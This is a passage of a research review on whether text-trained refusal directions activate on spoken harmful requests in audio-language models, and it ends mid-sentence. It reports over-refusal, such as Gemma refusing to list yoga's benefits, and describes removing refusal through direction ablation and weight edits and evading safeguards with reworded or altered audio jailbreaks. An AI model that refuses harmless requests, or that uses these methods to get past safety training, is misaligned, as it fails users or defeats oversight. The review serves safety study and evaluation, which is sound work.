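# Do refusal representations learned from text activate on spoken harmful requests in audio-language models?

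## How a model trained to refuse in text comes to hear speech

An audio-language model is a language model that takes audio as input, usually alongside text. Developers typically build one by taking a text language model that already follows instructions, called the text backbone, and attaching a front end that turns sound into vectors the backbone can process. In most cases the backbone has already gone through safety training, in which developers fine-tune a chat model to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones.

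Refusal training uses written examples. A spoken harmful request reaches the backbone as a sequence of vectors unlike any that typing produces. Nothing in the design guarantees that the model will refuse it as it would the typed version, and sometimes the model complies. In text models, researchers have traced refusal to a direction in the space of internal vectors along which the tendency to refuse varies. If spoken requests move the model along the same direction, refusal has carried over from text to speech in a fairly literal sense. Testing this requires some knowledge of how the model processes sound before it produces the first word of its answer.

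### From a recording to the first output token

*Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, processes speech. The system resamples the recording to 16 kHz and computes a mel-spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands. The analysis window is 25 milliseconds long and moves in 10-millisecond steps, so a four-second request produces about 400 columns. An audio encoder, initialised with the weights of the speech recogniser Whisper, compresses these columns into about 100 vectors, each covering roughly 40 milliseconds.

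Other models compress further. In Voxtral, from the French company Mistral AI, the encoder produces 50 vectors per second and a small second network merges every four into one, leaving 12.5 per second, or 50 for the same request. *Voxtral* (2025) gives the practical reason that half an hour of audio at the original rate would fill 90,000 positions. It also conjectures that each vector at the lower rate may hold about as much information as one text token. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives a rate of 6.25 per second for Alibaba's newer model.

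A projector, which many developers call an adapter, converts the encoder's vectors into vectors of the size and meaning that the backbone can use. In the notation of *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026), the encoder $E$ turns a recording $x$ into $T$ vectors of dimension $d_E$, and the projector is a learned map $P_\theta: \mathbb{R}^{d_E} \to \mathbb{R}^{d_{\mathcal{L}}}$ into the input space of the language model $\mathcal{L}$. Its outputs take the place of word embeddings. In Ultravox, a speech model by the company Fixie.ai, the prompt is ordinary text with a placeholder token, which the software replaces with the audio vectors, according to *Model Card for Ultravox*. The typed request would have supplied a dozen or so embeddings from a lookup table, while the spoken one supplies many more vectors, which can reflect voice, pace and background noise as well as words.

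From here on, speech and text take the same route. The backbone is a stack of transformer layers, 28 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. At every position the model holds a vector, and each layer adds something to it: an attention step brings in information from the current and earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) transforms the result. Writing $\mathbf{x}_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $\ell$,

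$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Such a vector, at one layer and one position, is called an activation. A chat prompt ends with a few fixed template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last template token's position has access to the whole request, and the model computes its scores for the first output token from there. It is also the natural place to compare speech with text, because both prompts end on the same template token even though the spoken and written versions of a request differ in length and don't align word by word.

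The first output token is informative because refusals tend to open in stock ways. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, turn this into a number, the refusal margin. With $z_t(x)$ the model's score for token $t$ after prompt $x$, $\mathcal{R}$ a fixed list of refusal openers (those that begin "I'm sorry", for instance) and $\mathcal{C}$ a list of compliance openers such as "Sure",

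$$G(x) = \log \frac{\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \exp z_r(x)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp z_c(x)}.$$

A higher $G$ means the model leans more strongly towards refusal. $G$ is still a proxy, and on 180 outputs of Qwen2.5-Omni its sign matched an automated judge's verdict on the full answer 81% of the time.

### Transcripts outside and inside the model

An older way to let a language model take spoken input is a pipeline, or cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model reads only that transcript. If the text model complies with a harmful spoken request, either the recogniser mistranscribed the request or the model would have complied with the typed version too.

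An audio-language model has no separate transcription step, though it may do something similar internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech models with cascades, in which Whisper transcribes the speech and a text model answers from the transcript. Each cascade used the same text backbone as the speech model, so that differences in reasoning ability would not be mistaken for differences in listening. Ultravox and its cascade gave nearly the same answers when sorting news stories by topic, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.93 (1 is perfect). When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio, an earlier Alibaba model, agreed less with its own cascade, between 0.54 and 0.85 depending on the task. Billa also decoded the activations of intermediate layers into words using the model's output vocabulary. Words from the transcript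 emerged in the later layers. At the last layer, 34% of the tokens decoded from Ultravox occurred in the transcript, while Qwen2-Audio peaked at 23%.

Erasing the activation directions that predict the transcript's first word reduced both models' accuracy to almost zero on every task, which Billa takes as proof that they depend on an internal text representation. But one task was a two-way choice between positive and negative sentiment, where guessing scores about half, so a near-zero score suggests that the erasure also stopped the models from producing valid answers. The behavioural agreement is better evidence. It gives a reason to expect that speech will trigger refusal learned from text, more so in Ultravox than in Qwen2-Audio, but none of Billa's tasks involved harmful requests.

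Some designs fall between the two. DeSTA2.5-Audio (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which is built on a Llama backbone, can place the embeddings of a text transcript next to the continuous audio vectors. When such a model refuses a spoken request, the refusal may be due entirely to the transcript.

### Frozen and retrained backbones

Models also differ in what audio training does to the backbone. Ultravox's developers froze the weights of the encoder and the Llama backbone and trained only the adapter, to match the output scores that the backbone gives for text. Lu and colleagues froze the same parts and used the backbone to generate the training targets from text descriptions of each clip, so that the adapter would not have to imitate another model's style. In *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models*, Kubo, Sun and Tang (2026) bypass the backbone's input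 with a separate module that writes audio information straight into the short-term memory that the backbone uses during attention. They point out that a frozen backbone keeps its text-only performance "by construction". Freezing also preserves its refusals of typed requests, but it does not guarantee refusals of spoken ones, because unchanged weights can still respond differently to unfamiliar vectors.

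Qwen2.5-Omni's developers initialised its backbone from Qwen2.5 and kept it frozen while they trained the encoders and adapters. They then trained the whole model, adding 800 billion tokens of image and video data, 300 billion of audio and 100 billion of video with sound, and kept pure text in the mixture to maintain language ability. *Audio Flamingo 3* (2025) reports the same order, with two stages on a frozen backbone before the whole model was fine-tuned, and *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) reports it for the successor model. Mistral froze Voxtral's backbone only for a first warm-up pass over the data. In later training it converted written user messages into synthetic speech, and when it tuned the model on preferences between answers, it used a text-based reward model to score the answers from a transcript of the conversation.

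Retraining the text backbone on audio makes it harder to tell whether the model inherited its refusal behavior from text. If a retrained model complies with a harmful spoken request, it may process speech poorly, or its refusal may have weakened for both speech and text. Giving the same model the typed request distinguishes these cases. Comparing the model with the original text backbone shows how audio training changed refusal overall. If the backbone was frozen, the two comparisons are equivalent because audio training didn't change how it responds to text.

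### Fitting a direction

The method for finding a refusal direction comes from text models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, fitted one by difference of means. Take two groups of prompts, $A$ and $B$, record the activation $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ of each prompt $i$ at layer $\ell$ and one fixed position, and subtract the average of $B$ from the average of $A$:

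$$\mathbf{r}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\mathbf{r}^{(\ell)}}{\lVert \mathbf{r}^{(\ell)} \rVert}.$$

The length of $\mathbf{r}$ is the distance between the two averages, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the same vector rescaled to length 1. The projection of an activation $\mathbf{h}$ onto this direction, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{h}$, measures how far $\mathbf{h}$ extends along it. Ablation removes the component of $\mathbf{h}$ along the direction, $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, to test whether behaviour depends on it. Steering adds the direction with some strength $k$, $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + k\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, to test whether more of it changes behaviour.

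What the direction represents depends on which requests are in each group. Arditi and colleagues and Foo and Lee all put harmful requests in $A$ and harmless ones in $B$. The resulting direction includes any consistent difference between the groups, such as harmfulness, the model's upcoming refusal, and perhaps wording. The alternative is to use only harmful requests, with those the model refused in $A$ and those it complied with in $B$. Since both groups are then harmful, the direction should be more closely tied to the decision to refuse, although the refused requests may also be more blatantly harmful. This contrast requires a model that sometimes complies with harmful requests. Foo and Lee measured a baseline refusal rate of 1.00 for Qwen2.5-Omni on harmful speech, which leaves almost no requests for $B$.

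Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this worked example uses two. Suppose two harmful written requests give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones give (1, 1) and (3, −1). The averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives $\mathbf{r}$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful requests project to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 and 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.0, and the harmless ones project to 1.4 and 1.0.

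Ablating the direction from the first harmful request subtracts 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.84, 5.12) and leaves (0.16, −0.12), whose projection is zero. Both harmless requests have higher projections, so ablation does not turn a harmful request into a typical harmless one. Steering the harmless request at (1, 1) with $k$ = 5, the full distance between the averages, moves it to (4, 5), the same point as the first harmful request. If refusal depends on this direction, the model should now refuse the harmless request.

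Suppose the model refused the request at (4, 5) but complied with the one at (6, 3). Subtracting the second point from the first gives the arrow (−2, 2). The cosine between this arrow and (3, 4) is only 0.14, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The numbers are contrived, and one request per group is too few for a real estimate, but the example shows how the two recipes can yield quite different directions from the same model.

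### What the text experiments found

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. This gave one candidate direction for every combination of layer and token position in the part of the chat template that follows the instruction. They used separate validation prompts to choose the candidate that best suppressed refusal when ablated and best induced it when added, with little other change in behaviour. The result is called a refusal direction because they selected it for its effect on refusal, although the instructions were labelled by harmfulness.

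Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating the chosen direction at every layer and position lowered refusal rates and led the models to produce unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer raised refusal rates on 100 harmless instructions. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The ablation was fairly selective. In the largest model of each family, it changed scores on standard tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic by at most 1.5 percentage points, though it lowered scores on a test of truthfulness by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

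Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent by editing the weights and tested the edited models on 159 further harmful requests. The attack success rate, the share of requests that receive a harmful answer, was 79.2% for Qwen 7B. For Llama-2 7B, the rate depended on the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). It was 22.6% with the model's default prompt and 79.9% without it. One direction can therefore account for much of a model's refusal without being its only cause.

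A smaller experiment in the same paper is the closest to the speech case. The researchers took harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refused and appended a string of text optimised to defeat refusal. At the last position, the activations' similarity to the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless requests, but it stayed high with a random string of equal length. The experiment covered only one model and one string, but speech could in principle also weaken the refusal signal by changing the form of the input while the request stays the same.

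Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of the refusal direction is unclear and that it could stand for "harm" or "danger". This matters for speech because finding harm information in a spoken request does not settle whether the model will refuse. A harm signal is internal information that a request is harmful, while a refusal signal is internal information that pushes the model towards declining. The two usually occur together, but a refusal signal can occur without real harm when a model refuses a harmless request (over-refusal), and a model might register harm and answer anyway. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that the two are distinct inside text models.

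### Readable information and used information

Many studies look for such signals with linear probes. A probe computes $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h} + b$ from an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and predicts "harmful" when the result is positive. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and offset $b$ are learned from labelled examples. Projecting onto $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and choosing a cut-off is a simple version. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request receives a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

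A high AUROC shows that a probe can read information from a layer, but not whether later layers use it. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee separated harmful from benign speech almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.997, yet ablating the direction at that layer changed the refusal margin by only −0.10. At layer 16 the AUROC was just as high, but the same ablation changed the margin by −7.10. The probe alone could not have revealed this difference. Billa found something similar in Ultravox. Loudness and, to a lesser extent, pitch were readable throughout the model, but erasing them lowered its score on recognising emotion in speech by just 3.1 percentage points, even though tone of voice should help with that task. A weak effect at one layer does not prove that the information is unused, since later layers may rebuild what the experimenter removed.

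AUROC also doesn't measure how large the projections are. Suppose the spoken version of the first harmful request in the worked example lands at (6, 1). Its projection is 4.4, compared with 6.4 for the written version. It still ranks above both harmless requests, so separation is still perfect. If the model refused only when the projection was above 5, it would refuse the written request and answer the spoken one.

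### What it could mean for the text representation to activate on speech

Saying that a text-trained refusal representation "activates on speech" can mean that the two media share a *direction*. To test this, researchers fit one arrow from written prompts and another from spoken ones, then compute the cosine between them. In several thousand dimensions, two random arrows would have a cosine near 0, so even a moderate value is evidence of overlap. But the cosine ignores length. If harmful and harmless speech in the example differed by (1.8, 2.4), the cosine with the text arrow (3, 4) would be exactly 1, even though the gap between the groups would be 3 in speech and 5 in text.

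It can also mean that speech reaches the same *strength*. To test this, the same words are given as text and as speech, and both activations are projected onto the direction fitted on text. Only the part of the displacement along that direction bears on refusal, if refusal depends on that direction at all, so the total distance between the two activations is a poor guide. For example, a spoken version at (8, 2) is 5 units from the written one at (4, 5), while the spoken version at (6, 1) is only about 4.5 units away. But (8, 2) projects to 6.4, the same as the written one, because its displacement is at right angles to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$.

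The most demanding reading requires the direction to have the same *causal effect*, so that intervening on the text-fitted direction while the model processes speech changes refusal as it does for text, or as a direction fitted on speech would. The causal effect need not track the cosine closely. At layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee found a cosine of 0.76 between the text and speech directions, but ablating the text direction during speech processing reproduced 0.99 of the effect of ablating the speech direction. Ablation and steering also support different conclusions, because ablation can lower refusal only if the spoken request produced some of the component, while steering adds the component and so can make a model refuse a spoken request that never activated the direction.

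## When spoken requests are refused less often than written ones

The geometry of refusal in speech matters most if models treat spoken and written requests differently. Early red-teaming work, in which researchers try to provoke unsafe answers, suggested that they do. The title of a 2025 study by Yang, Qu, Shareghi and Haffari described audio as the Achilles' heel of these models, and *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the study among the evidence that audio can weaken safeguards that work in text. JALMBench, also from 2025, converted existing text safety tests into synthetic speech, along with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusal). According to *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026), benchmarks of this type test whether safety training on text carries over to spoken requests.

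Claims about a gap between speech and text can concern three situations. Someone may read a harmful request aloud, combine speech with typed text, or deliberately change the wording or sound of the request to avoid a refusal. Reading aloud is the fairest test of whether refusal carries over from text to speech, because it changes only the medium.

### Requests read aloud

In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the 200 standard requests from HarmBench, a common safety test, both in writing and in a synthetic voice. They also used BeaverTails, a larger collection of harmful and harmless requests. Its spoken version was a random sample of 1,000, so the written and spoken sets are not matched pairs. A language model judged each answer safe or unsafe. The table gives the paper's refusal success rate, which is the percentage of harmful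 requests that received a safe answer.

| Model | HarmBench, written | HarmBench, spoken | BeaverTails, written | BeaverTails, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 81.33 | 83.50 | 81.59 | 81.72 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 83.67 | 79.33 | 95.38 | 94.73 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 77.83 | 76.33 | 77.26 | 89.10 |

On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 2.2 points higher with speech than with text, while Baichuan-Omni scored 4.3 points lower and MiniCPM-o 1.5 points lower. With 200 requests and a rate near 80%, each score has a standard error of up to about 2.8 points, so none of the three differences is clearly more than chance. A model can also have equal averages in both media while refusing some requests only in speech and an equal number of others only in text.

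VoxSafeBench is larger and includes closed models. Its first tier covers requests whose words are themselves harmful, and its second covers harmless words that become risky because of the speaker's voice or surroundings. The part on explicit harm has 8,708 requests in English and Chinese, covering 20 kinds of harm. Each request exists as text, clean synthetic speech, and speech that varies in accent, age, gender, emotion and background sound. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused or redirected without harmful detail.

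| Model | English: text | English: clean speech | English: varied speech | Chinese: text | Chinese: clean speech | Chinese: varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| Mimo-Audio, reasoning | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
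| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0 | 97.3 | – | 97.2 | 94.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 91.0 |

GPT-4o-Audio has no text figures because it did not support text-only input. Among the other seven models, the largest fall in refusal rate from text to clean speech is 1.6 points, for Kimi-Audio in Chinese. The largest fall with varied speech is 4.4 points, for Gemini-3-Flash in Chinese. In English, Gemini-3-Pro refuses spoken requests 9.6 points more often than written ones. Refusal inherited from text alone would not obviously produce this increase. Google may have given the model some safety training on speech, in which case its high refusal rate is little evidence of whether refusal carries over from text.

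The same benchmark also prompted each model to classify requests as safe or unsafe, and these labels differed between text and speech much more than refusal rates did. In English, Mimo-Audio labeled 12.3% of the written requests and 81.0% of the clean spoken ones unsafe, though it refused about 94% of both when it had to respond to them. Kimi-Audio labeled 77.4% unsafe in text and 58.5% in clean speech, again with almost no change in refusal. A model's safety labels are therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether it refuses.

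Refusal of explicit harm may also carry over to speech when other kinds of refusal do not. VoxSafeBench includes requests to repeat, format, check or save private credentials such as account numbers and passwords. Gemini-3-Pro refused 75.9% of these in text but only 21.1% in clean speech, and Gemini-3-Flash fell from 31.5% to 1.8%. The open models refused at most about a third in text and slightly more in speech. In English, Gemini-3-Pro identified the credentials about as often in clean speech (76.9%) as in text (73.9%), so its drop in refusals does not seem to come from failing to notice them.

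Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, report a larger gap for two other models, Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. They presented 1,400 unsafe prompts, 100 in each of 14 categories, both as text and in a single synthetic American voice. By their measure, safety was about 31% lower with speech than with text for Qwen2-Audio and 22% lower for Phi-4.

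These two figures are hard to interpret because the paper gives no separate refusal rates for text. They are very unlikely to describe a relative fall in the share of safe answers, because about 88% of Qwen2-Audio's scored answers were refusals or otherwise harmless, and a 31% fall to that level would have to start above 100%. If the measure compares refusal rates instead, Qwen2-Audio's 46% refusal rate in speech would imply about 67% in text. The result gives reason to expect a gap between speech and text in some models, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

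### Speech with accompanying text

Wang, Li and colleagues also split each of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench between text and audio, leaving the harmful item out of the typed part and supplying it in the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni refused 83.7% of these split requests, compared with about 97% when the whole request was either typed or spoken. It accepted 98.3% of harmless requests that combined text and audio.

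Speech alone may not explain the drop in refusals, because splitting a request changes more than the medium. The model has to connect two fragments to identify the request, and the typed fragment may look harmless alone. Refusal fell further when an image or a video supplied the missing item, to 78.9% and 74.2% respectively. All of these requests were split, so a proper control would divide the same request between two typed messages or two recordings.

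Developers often also add written instructions to a complete spoken request, such as a system prompt that asks the model to behave responsibly. Wang, Li and colleagues tested a reminder of this kind, placed before and after the user's request. It raised refusal of written HarmBench requests to 93.7% in Qwen2.5-Omni and 99.3% in both Baichuan-Omni and MiniCPM-o. Refusal of spoken requests hardly changed, at 83.2%, 79.3% and 76.0% respectively, which left gaps between text and speech of 10.5, 20.0 and 23.3 points.

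The models, requests and voice were the same as in the first table. A study that included the written safety reminder by default would have reported that spoken requests bypass refusal, while one without it would have found almost no difference between speech and text. The result also suggests that the reminder had little effect on how these models responded to the recordings.

That may not be true of written instructions in general. Feng and colleagues gave ten open models 100 harmful requests in speech and measured an average attack success rate of 7.1%. A defensive system prompt lowered it to 0.3% but also raised refusals of harmless spoken requests from 17.1% to 46.1%, so part of the protection came from refusing more requests overall. The two studies used different prompts, requests and sets of models, any of which could explain the different results.

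### Reworded requests and altered recordings

Most of the alarming figures about speech come from inputs altered to avoid refusal. Some alterations change the wording, which can also be done in text. In the VoxSafeBench results for single-message jailbreaks, refusal was higher in speech than in text in 13 of 14 comparisons (seven model variants in two languages). Gemini-3-Flash, for example, refused 17.4% of the English jailbreaks in text and 47.7% in speech. The exception was Kimi-Audio in English, which refused 78.0% in text and 63.3% in speech.

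When the attack ran over several turns, refusal rates were low in both text and speech, and neither was consistently lower. In English, Qwen3-Omni refused 12.5% of the time in text and 19.2% in speech, but in Chinese it refused 10.0% of the time in text and 5.0% in speech.

VoxSafeBench attributes the advantage of speech to the models' helpfulness, since they tend to write longer and more detailed unsafe answers to text requests and more often fall back on short refusals to spoken ones. Poor comprehension could also contribute. A jailbreak works by leading the model through some framing or argument, which is harder when the model can't follow a long recording. In that case, the higher refusal rate would be due more to poor comprehension than to better safety.

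Changes to the sound itself have no exact text counterpart. The average attack success rates that Feng and colleagues measured on their ten models, without any defence, were:

| Input | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1 |
| Reworded request, three types | 16.5 to 37.6 |
| Recording altered by audio processing | 22.3 |
| Request spoken in different ways | 45.8 |

The 45.8% counts a request as a success if any of up to 20 attempts produced a harmful answer. Audio processing was also allowed up to 20 attempts per request, but plain speech was allowed only one. If each attempt independently succeeded 3% of the time, about 46% of requests would succeed at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time, but the calculation shows that the rate could reach 45.8% without any single way of speaking being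 especially effective.

The study also has no text baseline. It shows that harmful requests succeed more often when an attacker can keep changing the speech, which is a practical weakness. A test of whether speech is more vulnerable than text would have to give a text attacker the same number of rewordings.

### How a test can create or hide a gap

The choice of requests limits how much refusal rates can differ between speech and text. Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of Foo and Lee's harmful speech, but Wang, Li and colleagues found about 97% refusal for single-medium requests from AdvBench and only 81% to 84% on HarmBench. When nearly every request is blatant enough to be refused, a weaker refusal signal in speech may still be strong enough to trigger refusal, in which case the refusal rates will look equal. The direction of the difference can also depend on the benchmark. MiniCPM-o's refusal rate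 was 1.5 points lower for speech than for text on HarmBench and 11.8 points higher on BeaverTails, although the BeaverTails figure is less reliable because the spoken and written requests were not matched pairs.

How answers are judged matters because many are neither refusals nor harmful. Aloufi and colleagues sorted answers into outright refusals, harmless answers that do not refuse, risky answers with warnings, and harmful answers. Phi-4 refused 50.0% of spoken requests and gave harmless answers to another 39.6%. Its score would therefore be 50% if only refusals counted and near 90% if every safe answer did. If spoken requests get more vague or evasive answers than written ones, counting only refusals will show a gap that does not appear when all safe answers count.

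Automated judges also make mistakes. In a sample of 50 answers, the judge used by Aloufi and colleagues agreed with a human expert, who was a co-author, on 68% of the safety labels. Errors at that rate could easily hide a difference of two or three points, particularly if the judge errs more on the kind of answer that one medium tends to produce.

These matched comparisons used synthetic voices, which can hold the words and speaker constant but may leave out some of the difficulty of ordinary speech. VoxSafeBench repeated some of its second-tier tests with human recordings and found average differences of at most 3.2 points. It did not repeat the explicit-harm test, so the first-tier result still needs to be checked with human speech.

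They also rewrote or removed requests that were awkward to speak, and discarded recordings in which Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong. This filter removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for the Chinese varieties. It sensibly keeps unintelligible audio out of the test, but it also removes some of the speech that a model is most likely to misunderstand, so the small gap applies to speech that Whisper transcribes well. Accent can matter even when the words are the same. Aloufi and colleagues found that the safety of Phi-4's answers differed more between African accents and English or American ones than between other pairs of accents.

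### Checking that the model understood

If a model mishears a request, its reply doesn't show whether it would have refused had it understood. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 written requests and gives harmful answers to the other 10. When the requests are spoken, it misunderstands 10 of those it refused in writing and gives irrelevant replies, but otherwise behaves the same. A judge that counts refusals will report a fall from 90% to 80%, while one that counts harmful answers will report 10% for both speech and text. Excluding the 10 misunderstood requests gives a spoken refusal rate of 80 out of 90, or 89%, which is close to the written rate and describes the model's safety more fairly.

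Aloufi and colleagues ran such a check before scoring safety. A language model judged whether each answer was meaningfully related to the question's intent. It was instructed to reject answers that were irrelevant or nonsensical, merely repeated the question, or clearly misunderstood it. Refusals and safe deflections could still pass. The researchers calculated refusal rates and attack success rates only on the answers that passed. The judge agreed with the human expert on 96% of comprehension labels, far more often than on safety labels.

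The reported percentages for each category are consistent with the check removing about 9% of Qwen2-Audio's answers and 4% of Phi-4's. Those shares are larger than most of the differences between written and spoken refusal rates in the two plain-speech tables. If models misunderstand spoken requests more often than written ones, and a judge counts the resulting answers as safe, the misunderstandings could hide a real drop in refusals of similar size.

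However, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is related to any harmful question, so it passes the check even if the model recognised only one alarming word, or refused because it could not interpret the recording. Asking the model to repeat or summarise the request in a separate trial would identify some of these cases, but it would not prove that the model interpreted the request the same way when it refused.

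### Harmless speech as a control

A high refusal rate in speech also means less if the model refuses harmless speech as readily. Wang, Li and colleagues found that MiniCPM-o refused harmful BeaverTails requests more often in speech than in writing, but it also accepted fewer harmless requests (73.9% in speech, 81.2% in writing). The model may be more cautious about speech in general. Baichuan-Omni accepted more harmless requests in speech (78.8%) than in writing (73.1%), while its refusal rate for harmful requests barely changed.

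*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for over-refusal in audio. It pairs speech that sounds harmful on its own with background sound that gives it an innocent explanation, such as an emergency response or a sports event. The basic set has 500 recordings, with ten spoken requests for each of 50 background scenes. Variations in the speaker's gender, emotion and speed bring the total to 3,000. Three people checked a sample and, by majority vote, judged 92.0% of the speech harmful when heard alone and 95.3% of the full recordings harmless.

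The 12 models refused between 17.8% (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2% (a version of Gemini 2.5) of the harmless recordings. The benchmark also measured how often they refused the speech without its background, where refusal is the right response, and combined this rate with the share of harmless recordings they accepted into one balanced score. Calculating backward from that score gives a refusal rate of about 83% on the speech alone for both Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.5, so Qwen2-Audio distinguished the two situations far better. GPT-Audio-Mini refused only 20.2% of the harmless recordings, but it also refused only about 26% of the speech alone, which suggests that it seldom refused anything in the test.

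AOR-Bench does not isolate the effect of hearing a request instead of reading it, because the model also has to interpret the background. A matched comparison needs both harmful and harmless requests, each worded the same in speech and text. If refusals rise or fall by similar amounts for both kinds of request, the model's general caution has changed, but it may still tell harmful requests from harmless ones just as well.

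## The view that speech activates the refusal direction inherited from text

In most of the matched tests, models refuse plain speech about as often as text, and the simplest explanation is that one mechanism produces both refusals. In this account, the front end turns speech into vectors that the backbone can process much like typed words. By the middle layers, the backbone's activations represent what the speaker is asking for, and a harmful request shifts them along the refusal direction learned from text, so the model can refuse spoken requests without separate training.

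Foo and Lee tested two predictions of this view. Removing the refusal direction inside the backbone should weaken refusal of spoken requests, and removing a direction fitted on written requests should weaken it about as much as removing one fitted on speech.

### Removing the direction one site at a time

Foo and Lee took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories from three text safety tests, mostly AdvBench, and converted them to speech with a synthesiser. They paired each one with a harmless request on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with one about how incident responders contain it. Without this pairing, the fitted direction might mostly reflect differences in subject rather than harmfulness. But the harmless requests came from a fixed set of templates, so they differ from the harmful ones in phrasing as well as intent.

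At each backbone layer they tested, the researchers fitted a difference-of-means direction on speech at the last position of the prompt. The projector has no comparable position, so they first averaged its audio vectors within each clip. After ablating the direction, they rescaled the activation to its original length, so a shorter vector cannot explain a change in refusal. They did this at every token position but at only one layer per run, which shows where in the model refusal depends on the direction. Arditi and colleagues had ablated one direction at all layers together, which shows only that refusal depends on it somewhere in the model.

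A direction can look effective only because it reflects the vocabulary of the requests used to fit it. To guard against this, Foo and Lee fitted directions on ten categories and tested them on the other four (drugs, cyber, biological and chemical harm, and fraud), which gave 238 test pairs. In a second version, they left out one category at a time, covering 13 of the 14 categories and 584 pairs.

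They measured the effect as $\Delta G$, the refusal margin of harmful speech after ablation minus its margin before. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusal openers to that of compliance openers, so a change of −7.10 divides that ratio by about 1,200.

| Site in Qwen2.5-Omni | $\Delta G$, four categories held out | $\Delta G$, one category held out at a time |
|---|---|---|
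| Projector, one direction | −0.013 | −0.005 |
| Projector, 16 directions together | −0.14 | – |
| Backbone layer 8 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Backbone layer 14 | −2.51 | −3.29 |
| Backbone layer 16 | −7.10 | −7.53 |
| Backbone layer 17 | −9.19 | – |
| Backbone layer 20 | −5.43 | −4.96 |

Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any site. The effect of the fitted direction started to grow around layer 14, was largest between layers 15 and 18, and was still about half its maximum at layer 26 of 28. Some of this effect probably comes from phrasing, since the change at layer 16 was only −1.79 when the researchers refitted the direction with naturally worded harmless requests.

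Adding the layer-16 direction to harmless speech had the opposite effect. When the added vector was as long as the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, the margin rose by 7.24, while random directions changed it by −0.24.

Foo and Lee also checked whether they could undo the ablation by restoring a single number. For each harmful clip they recorded the projection $a_i = \hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{h}_i$ at the last position, ablated the direction, and added $a_i\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ back at every position. The share of the effect that this restored is

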